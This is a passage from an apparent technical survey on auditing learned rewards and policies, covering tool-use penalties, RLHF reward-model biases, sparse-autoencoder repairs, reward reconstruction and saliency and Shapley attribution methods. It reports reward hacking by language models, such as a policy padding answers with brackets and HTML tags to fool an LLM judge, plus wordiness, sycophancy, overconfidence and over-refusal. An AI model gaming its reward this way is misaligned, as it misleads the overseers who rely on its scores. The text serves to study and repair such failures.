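where R is the reward for a right answer, ΔC the extra cost of using the tool and λ the weight on cost. If a right answer earns 1 and a call costs 0.05, the call must raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. With an outcome-only reward λ is zero, so even a minute improvement justifies another call. In their experiments, outcome-only training took a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Further training with a charge of 0.05 per call on right answers left the model making about two-thirds fewer calls on three mathematical tests than the outcome-only version. Average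 accuracy fell by 1.1 points, but on one of the two harder tests it fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. A flat charge applies to useful calls as well as useless ones.

*Spurious Tool Use* charges only for calls that a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, labels unnecessary:

r_total = r_task + Σ r_t, with r_t = −α if call t is unnecessary and 0 otherwise.

The researchers set α = 0.5, so a right answer earns 0.5 with one unnecessary call and 0 with two, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best. The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the agent's input to it. It counts a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool.

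With the penalty, the search rate on GSM8K with the web-index line fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy was 92.8%. The other cues also lost nearly all their effect. But the study reports these results only for mathematical tests, where an agent that never searched would do just as well. In these runs, no mathematical question in training carried the cue, so the penalty never applied to the searches it was meant to stop. The agent may have learned to search only for factual questions, or just to search less. Measuring its search rate and accuracy on factual questions would show which.

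The judge is also a proxy, and its mistakes become part of the reward. Accuracy on factual questions rose by about 30 percentage points in training. If searching accounts for that whole gain, a search adds about 0.3 to the expected reward, while a wrong "unnecessary" label subtracts 0.5. On that estimate, searching would lower the expected reward if the judge mislabelled more than 60% of the searches the agent needed. Some mislabelling is likely, because a competent judge may know facts that a small agent has to look up.

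Training can also exploit a judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true reward plus bias and random noise, and describes reward hacking as training that increases the bias. In a GSM8K experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model judged whether answers were correct. The judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, because the policy had learned to raise its scores by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. A policy could exploit the tool judge in a similar way, since that judge also reads text the policy writes, and 30 training steps may be too few for the problem to appear.

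An LLM judge that agrees with people on a few examples may agree with them much less often on a larger set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

Some methods avoid a judge of necessity by checking whether the agent itself needed the tool. *TACO* (2026) compares the agent's answers before and after a call. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make at least 2 of every 16 attempts at a question without tools, and change the reward R of each attempt to

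[d + (1 − d) · ε] · R,

where d is the share of attempts that fail and ε falls below 1 as an attempt makes more calls than the most economical right one. If every attempt succeeds, d is 0 and extra calls reduce the reward by the full factor ε. If only one in 16 succeeds, they can reduce it by at most about 6%, so the agent can still afford to use tools on hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 18% fewer calls than one trained with GRPO and scored 7% higher on average, although the method also changed how training weighted individual words. Such comparisons still depend on the training questions. If the cue never appears on a mathematical question in training, they cannot detect the searches it would trigger there.

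## Biases passed on by rewards learned from human preferences

A program can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful in the way it can check whether a sum is right. For tasks like writing such a letter, developers collect judgements from people or AI models and train a network, called the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward when the policy trains. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If judges favour something they shouldn't, such as length, the reward model will learn to favour it too. It can also learn a bias from sound judgements if the good responses in the data happen to share an irrelevant feature.

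### Two explanations for the same choices

The usual data are comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two responses than to give each a number. The reward model assigns every response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

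Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features,

r = a · quality + b · length,

with quality in points and length in hundreds of words. Suppose also that in every comparison, each extra point of quality comes with 100 extra words. An answer that is one point better then leads by a + b. If judges choose it 88% of the time, a + b must be 2, but the data contain nothing that could determine a and b separately. The table shows how three reward models that fit the choices equally well would score two new answers:

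| Weights | Quality 3, 300 words | Quality 2, 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 6 | 4 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 6 | 10 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 6 | 16 |

Only the first model prefers the better answer. More comparisons from the same source would not help, and neither would testing on held-out ones. Many training set-ups also penalize large weights, which makes the problem worse. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is 4 for the first and last models but 2 for the middle one, so training would produce the middle model, which gives length half the credit.

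The correlation between length and reward is less tidy in real data, but it can be strong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning that earned high rewards, with a median length of 1,211 words, to 1,000 that earned low rewards, with a median of 453. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Bias Substitution* that length is partly informative about quality, so it is hard to say how much reward length should earn.

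### How the policy finds the exceptions

RLHF normally penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

so each response y to a prompt x becomes more or less likely according to its score.

With the middle reward model (a = b = 1), padding a certain 300-word answer to 800 words with no gain in quality adds 5 points to its score. Suppose the starting model writes the short version 1,000 times as often as the padded one. At β = 1, the odds of the padded version rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it makes up 13% of the cases where the model writes either version. At β = 0.5, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the padded version makes up 96% of those cases, even though it was originally so rare that the comparisons might not include a single example.

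Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on this problem, reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks in which the true reward was known. To create the comparisons, they mixed random actions into the behaviour of an expert policy and ranked the results by true reward. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

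| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself had worked. On the reaching task, for instance, the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the successful one. The failing arm folded up and spun very fast because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data.

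Joint speeds and angles were distractor features, inputs that do not affect the true reward. Removing them all drastically improved the reaching policy. It did not help the feeding robot, whose reward model had learned the wrong relationship to a relevant feature, the distance from the spoon to the mouth. In nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the model learned to favour a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one. By that measure, moving the spoon from the mouth to 20 cm behind it is as much of an improvement as moving it from 20 cm in front to the mouth. The policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

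Noise in the preferences made the policies much worse, even though the reward models still predicted preferences accurately. With two of the four kinds of noise, the reward model predicted choices at least as well as one trained on noiseless preferences. One of these simulated a user who skips comparisons between two bad attempts, which removes information about bad behaviour. Accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

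Hiding relevant information from the reward model did similar damage. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

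These reward models were tiny, with two hidden layers, and none of the preferences came from humans. The accuracy figures still illustrate that a preference test covers only the kinds of behaviour in its own data.

One remedy is to choose comparisons that separate the candidate features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this in small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Recordings of agents that walk to the goal and stop there can't show whether the reward is for reaching the goal or for still water. Their algorithm selects for judgement whichever recording would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and places each one in a complete ranking. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7,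 mainly because fewer of the five runs learned the wrong goal. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical evidence across tasks is weak, and the method can only choose among existing recordings.

### What saliency found in learned rewards

It would be better to catch a faulty reward before training a policy on it. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by applying saliency methods to reward models. They trained these models directly on the true reward values, so human error could not explain anything odd they found.

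In one grid world, a goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. Computing this reward properly requires comparing the pictures before and after a move, since the agent hides the block when it arrives. But the saliency maps showed that the network responded almost entirely to the second picture, suggesting it had learned a simpler rule, to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible.

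The researchers tested this with hand-made pictures. When they deleted the goal block, the network output nearly 1. When they added a second block and let the agent cover one, the network output nearly 0, although the correct value was 1. With many blocks on the grid, the output was negative.

In a world with two goals, policies trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, even though it looked likely to fail badly there. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still best. The maps correctly identified what the output depended on and were misleading only as a forecast of what a policy would do. Saliency methods treat all changes in output alike, whether or not they affect decisions. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the outputs but no decisions, while swapping the rewards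 of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs and yet change the whole policy.

The same thing happened in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The reward model relied on the score display, which changes the moment a point is won, and its output became noisy once the researchers removed the display. The average score of policies trained on the learned reward then fell from 712 to 540, but that of policies trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so there is no sign that removing the display hurt policies trained on the learned reward more.

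The wrong rule in the grid world could still be dangerous. If the agent could reach an object that deletes all the goal blocks, the learned reward model would reward it for doing so. An auditor therefore needs to know both which inputs the reward model uses and which situations a policy could bring about.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced a strange habit in a much larger system to the reward behind it. The company's GPT-5 models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming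 at the time.

With GPT-5.4 the habit became much more noticeable, and staff compared how often it occurred in different kinds of conversation. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

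The instructions could explain some of this, but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked.

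That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. Staff tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. They concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them. Training on the model's own outputs could then have reinforced it, and the examples used for the supervised training of GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often in those examples, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

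OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Staff added an instruction to suppress these mentions when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex.

Nearly all the evidence in this investigation came from counting words and comparing groups, which did not require looking inside the network. The decisive step was comparing scores within the same task, which ruled out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both the word "goblin" and high rewards. An intervention test, such as replacing "goblin" with "problem" in an answer and scoring it again, would have been stricter, because two outputs for the same task differ in more than one word. The evidence for how the habit spread is weaker, since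 it consists mainly of two rates rising together.

The method also depended on someone noticing the mentions of goblins. A slight tendency to agree with the user would be harder to find this way because it has no fixed vocabulary to count. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human or AI judgements, so the case shows how a reward for style can go wrong but not whose preferences were responsible.

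### Biases that survive in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark. They compared wrong answers to school maths problems with two correct versions, one of similar length (about 180 words) and one padded to about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer each correct version over the wrong answer equally often. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, favoured the shorter version and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded correct one.

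All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and every model scored a wrong answer higher without such a phrase than with it. A policy trained on these scores is rewarded for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

The researchers could reduce some biases by editing the vector of numbers, h, from which the reward model computes its score. They took the average difference between the vectors for padded and concise answers, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p, and removed that direction:

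h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This worked for length, uncertainty and a preference about the order of answers. It did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user even when the user is wrong, which no single direction seems to capture.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Individual numbers in a network's activations rarely have a clear meaning, because each one helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It computes

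z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one dictionary item, or feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features. The dictionary is much larger than the vector, often 16 or 32 times as large, so different concepts can have their own features.

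This procedure doesn't name the features, so researchers name each one by reading the texts on which it is strongest, or by having a language model read them. These names need checking. In an example from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini described one feature as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". The example texts, about staff at a payments app and houses for sale, shared the pair of asterisks that marks bold type. The description fits what people tend to put in bold, but an auditor looking for a formatting bias might overlook the feature.

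SAEs suit reward models because the last step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum of h. If an SAE breaks h into features, the score becomes a sum of each feature's strength times its weight. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model this way from the start. They cut a language model off at half its depth, attached an SAE and learned one weight per feature. For example, one feature that responds to calculations and programming has a weight of +0.0008. Changing a weight affects only the scores of responses in which that feature is active, so a developer can adjust one preference without affecting unrelated responses.

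### Removing biases, and what else goes with them

Sun and colleagues used existing SAEs to remove a reward model's preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, without retraining it. They created 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently stronger in the formatted versions. Most of the best candidates were in the first few layers, which fits the idea that formatting is a surface signal. They then set the top 10 features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

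The benchmark has a Hard part, where the wrong answer has the better formatting, an Easy part, where the right answer does, and a Normal part, where both are formatted similarly. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard part and fell by 5.1 on the Easy part and 1.0 on the Normal part. The fall on the Easy part is mostly desirable, because the models had been choosing some of those right answers because they were better formatted.

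The repair was far from complete. Accuracy averaged 83.0% on the Easy part and 53.5% on the Hard part, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model unaffected by presentation should do about equally well on both. Either the 10 features covered only some of the formatting bias or the models also responded to other differences in style.

Features that are safe to remove from one reward model may be important in another. When Sun and colleagues removed features they had found in one model from another model, Tulu, its accuracy on the Hard part rose from 33.9% to 62.3%. But it fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy part and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal part, so the edit also damaged Tulu's judgement of content. Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an SAE, worked even less well and left most of the models with accuracy close to chance.

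*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether stock phrases can reverse a reward model's choices, for example by adding "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse of two answers and a warning to the better one. For a reward model with 4 billion parameters, suppressing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that such phrases activated corrected 60.5% of the reversed choices, but it also cut the model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 83.0% to 57.9%. Training a small correction on all the SAE features corrected 95.2% with almost no loss of general accuracy. The same approach corrected only 33.3% of the choices that changed when a language model reworded the answers, since a rewording has no characteristic phrase to detect.

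The tests above cover only the reward model's choices. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, also trained policies on an edited reward. Their encoder resembles an SAE, but they used word counts and rewritten answers to assign features to named attributes during training. This raised the average correlation between a feature and its attribute from 0.26 for an ordinary SAE to 0.55. For each new dataset, the method then edits the reward model's final weights so that its scores depend less on the attributes that influence them most, such as length, confidence or sycophancy.

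Average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks when the researchers edited along directions found by measuring how activations varied with the attribute. Single edits along the dictionary directions gained only about half a point. Naming a feature accurately is therefore not enough to determine what to remove.

Training with the original reward increased the answers of a policy with 4 billion parameters from 274 words to 331, while training with the edited reward increased them to 285. A language model judge labeled 74% of the policy's answers needlessly wordy with the original reward and 58% with the edited one. It rated their quality 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. A second policy also became less wordy and less sycophantic with the edited reward, while its quality stayed almost the same.

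Lamparth and colleagues say that testing the trained policy is essential because removing one bias can push the policy towards another. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the length penalty, so the penalty was responsible.

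Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. In the earlier example, such a set might not contain the answers that the new policy will write. They reviewed 30 published repair methods and found that none reported enough evidence to certify success. They advise training or selecting with at least two policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. The *BIASREDUCER* experiments come close to this, but the judge did not rate confidence.

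### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

An outside auditor often has no access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover a reward by comparing a trained policy π with the model it started from, π₀. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x),

where C(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. If training made one answer four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first must have scored higher by β log 4, or 1.39β.

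IR3 avoids calculating these probabilities directly by training a new network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the starting model. The score the network learns to give is the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual scores was between 0.81 and 0.89. Policies trained on the reconstructed reward won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell them apart.

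The next step is to split the reconstructed reward into features with an SAE and find those that contribute unusually much to known examples of reward hacking. For a policy that had learned to write long answers, this picked out 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. Ranking responses by the total contribution of such features placed a hacked response above an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for ranking by word count. The advantage was larger for a policy that refused too many harmless requests, and penalizing the features in further training cut those refusals from 23.4% to 8.2%.

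IR3 needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the reward hacking it is supposed to find. Auditors don't have such examples when they don't know what to look for, as can happen when they audit a model deliberately trained to exploit reward-model biases.

A reconstruction also cannot be unique, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does doubling both the reward and β. These ambiguities are fairly harmless because they don't affect which response scores higher. The ambiguity described at the start of this section is more serious. If longer answers are also better in all the sampled responses, the reconstruction can attribute the reward to either length or quality. Training a new policy on the reconstructed reward and comparing it with the original is a good test of whether the reward accounts for the behaviour,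 but it can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

A reconstructed reward can fit a model's behavior perfectly and still differ from the reward used in training. The formula assumes that training found the best policy for one reward, with no habits carried over from elsewhere. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy instructions, although training rewarded those mentions only when the instructions were present. A reward reconstructed from ordinary conversations would therefore be positive for mentioning goblins. That would fairly summarize what the model had come to prefer, but an engineer who searched the rewards used for ordinary conversations would not find the cause.

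## Feature attribution: which inputs the policy responds to

An auditor can also examine the policy directly by changing its inputs and recording how its outputs change. Feature attribution methods do this systematically and score each input by how much it contributed to an output, such as the choice of an action. When the input is an image, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map.

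### Blurring one patch at a time

The best-known method for game agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. For each chosen point on the screen, it mixes the original frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M.

The mask M is highest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, so only a small patch gets blurred. The network then processes the altered frame. Before it computes action probabilities, it gives each action a a score uₐ, and the saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores:

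S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)².

The researchers repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 × 80 pixel frame. A second map uses the change in the critic's estimate of the return instead. They chose blurring because it removes information while adding little. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might respond to.

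Suppose the scores for moving up, staying and moving down are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, its saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1, and the agent no longer prefers to move up. If blurring another patch changes the original scores to 4, 3 and 2, that patch's saliency is 6, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. Greydanus and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities because this produced sharper maps.

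A blank area on the saliency map can also be misleading. Blurring the middle of a plain background leaves its pixels unchanged, so that area has zero saliency even if the policy chooses actions based on the background's colour.

The maps can still help researchers find a fault. Some agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man played badly, and their maps highlighted the maze corridors but not the ghosts. This prompted Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward, and they found that it did not penalize the agent for being caught by a ghost.

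The researchers' reading of a strong Pong agent is less convincing. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, and they concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. But the method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory, so it could still have used earlier frames to locate the ball. In a preliminary test, slightly weakening the memory changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, which fits this alternative.

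### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether the maps could expose a shortcut by planting one. They trained agents to imitate a strong player of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode the strong player's most likely move. Control agents trained on the same games with random values in those pixels.

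All the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the agents that had real hints from those that did not by watching them. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, where the agents with real hints responded to the hint pixels.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

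| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the main information that the agent with hints was using.

This case was easy because the hint pixels have no proper role in the game, so any response to them reveals a fault. The opponent's paddle in Pong does have a proper role, which is why maps that highlighted it looked fine for years. The survey also had no comparison group that watched the videos twice without maps, so some students might have changed their minds anyway. Even with the shortcut highlighted, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent.

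### Keeping only what matters to the chosen action

The blur formula adds up the changes for all actions, so it can highlight inputs that have little to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move attractive.

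Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one feature at a time and combines two measurements. It first converts the values Q of the available actions into shares, and calculates how much the share of the chosen action â falls:

P(â) = e^Q(â) / Σ e^Q(a), and Δp = P(â) before − P(â) after.

It then leaves out the chosen action, calculates the shares of the remaining ones among themselves, and measures how far these have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if nothing has changed. This gives a factor K that falls from 1 towards 0 as the shift grows. The saliency S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

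K = 1/(1 + D), and S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

Suppose there are three moves with values 2, 1 and 0, and the program chooses the one worth 2.

| Piece removed | New values | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, which helps every move equally | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight, which the chosen move relies on | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn, which was blocking another move | 2, 1, 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

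The method excludes the queen entirely. Removing the pawn reduces the chosen move's share more than removing the knight does, but K lowers the pawn's saliency below the knight's. The pawn's saliency is still fairly high, so the method gives less weight to pieces like it without excluding them.

Three expert players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's saliency maps matched their choices better than earlier methods. The maps also helped other players solve puzzles. Agreement with experts is evidence that the maps are plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but not that they are faithful to the program's computation.

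Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, and that some removals produce impossible positions, such as a board without a king. Removing one feature at a time also misses the importance of features that can substitute for each other. If two rooks guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, so neither is rated important even though losing both would lose the game.

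### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values deal with backups by considering every combination of features. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To explain a policy, the features become the players, and the payoff v(C) is the probability of an action when the policy knows only the features in the set C. With n features, the credit for feature i is

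φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. This is the average change in the payoff when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. For two features it is simply

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) proves that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit for an action's probability among the input features while meeting four conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the action's probability when all features are known and its probability when none are. Features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and features that never contribute must get none. If a policy is a mixture of two others, its credits must be the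 same mixture of theirs.

But a network needs a value for every input, so the analyst must choose how to fill in missing ones. The marginal approach draws them at random from the data, ignoring the known features. The conditional approach draws them only from states where the known features have the same values as in the current state.

Take the delivery robot that releases parcels at blue mailboxes and ignores doors. Suppose that half of its training views contain both a front door and a mailbox, and half contain neither. If it knows nothing about the current view, it releases the parcel with probability 0.5. The current view contains both, so with full knowledge the probability is 1. Under the marginal approach, knowing only about the door leaves it at 0.5, and knowing only about the mailbox raises it to 1:

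φ(door) = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

φ(mailbox) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Under the conditional approach, the door alone is enough to raise the probability to 1, because every training view with a door also has a mailbox. Then

φ(door) = φ(mailbox) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

The same calculation for other robots that behave identically in training gives:

| The robot releases the parcel if it sees | Marginal credit, door / mailbox | Conditional credit, door / mailbox |
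|---|---|---|
| a mailbox | 0 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| a door | 0.5 / 0 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| either one | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| both together | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

The conditional values are the same for all four robots, so they cannot reveal the shortcut. The problem persists even when the correlation is imperfect. If each cue is still present half the time but only 90% of views with a door have a mailbox, the door still gets 0.2 of the 0.5 total credit for the mailbox robot, which does not use it.

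Beechey and colleagues nevertheless prefer the conditional approach. Filling in features independently can create states that could never occur, and they argue that a policy's response to such a state is uninterpretable. Researchers outside reinforcement learning have had the same dispute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that marginal values are legitimate for explaining a particular model and conditional values for explaining correlations in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls marginal values, which it terms "interventional", the natural choice for debugging.

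The marginal approach is better for finding shortcuts as long as the mixed states are possible. Doors without mailboxes are common, and the robots' rules give different results for them. But mixing the squares of two chess positions could produce an impossible board with two white kings.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A 4 × 4 Minesweeper board has 16 squares, so it has 65,536 subsets, and Beechey and colleagues describe this game as close to the limit for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the values instead. One of these networks receives states with some features hidden and learns the average action probability given the visible ones. That average is the conditional payoff, so the faster method would not distinguish the four robots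 either.

### One action, the return, or a recurring behaviour

An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, a sign points right and the car turns right, but turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. The sign therefore gets credit for the action but none for the expected return, which is 8 either way. At the next junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. The expected return is 9 if the car can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess, so the information on the sign gets a credit of 5 for the expected return.

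An input can affect the return without helping to predict it. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the result. But if the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two marks in that line get the most credit for the return, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

Explaining a policy's actions is usually a better way to find a hidden bias than explaining its return. The line naming a web index made a language-model agent search the web during school maths problems but hardly changed its accuracy, so an attribution of the return would have assigned that line almost no importance.

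Explanations of single actions are hard to combine into an explanation of the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional credit for an action always averages zero over the states the policy visits. For example, the mailbox gets +0.25 in views that contain it and −0.25 in views that don't.

Some faults also exist only as a pattern. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music service that works well except that it answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". No single choice of the song needs explaining, since it is a perfectly good song. They therefore define a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy,

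m: Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. Their examples average some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. For the delivery robot, m could be the average probability of releasing a parcel over 100 photographs of mailboxes with no door nearby. A measure can also be a contrast,

m(π) = π(a | o_P) − π(a | o_Q),

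where o_P and o_Q might be the same photograph with and without the mailbox. That turns an intervention test into a number that engineers can track throughout training.

The demonstration uses a simulated car on a four-lane highway. Its reward has three parts: −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 per step for speed and up to 0.1 per step for keeping right. The car first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because three steps at full speed earn 1.2 more than three slow ones, which is more than the penalty for a crash, ignoring any reward lost after the crash.

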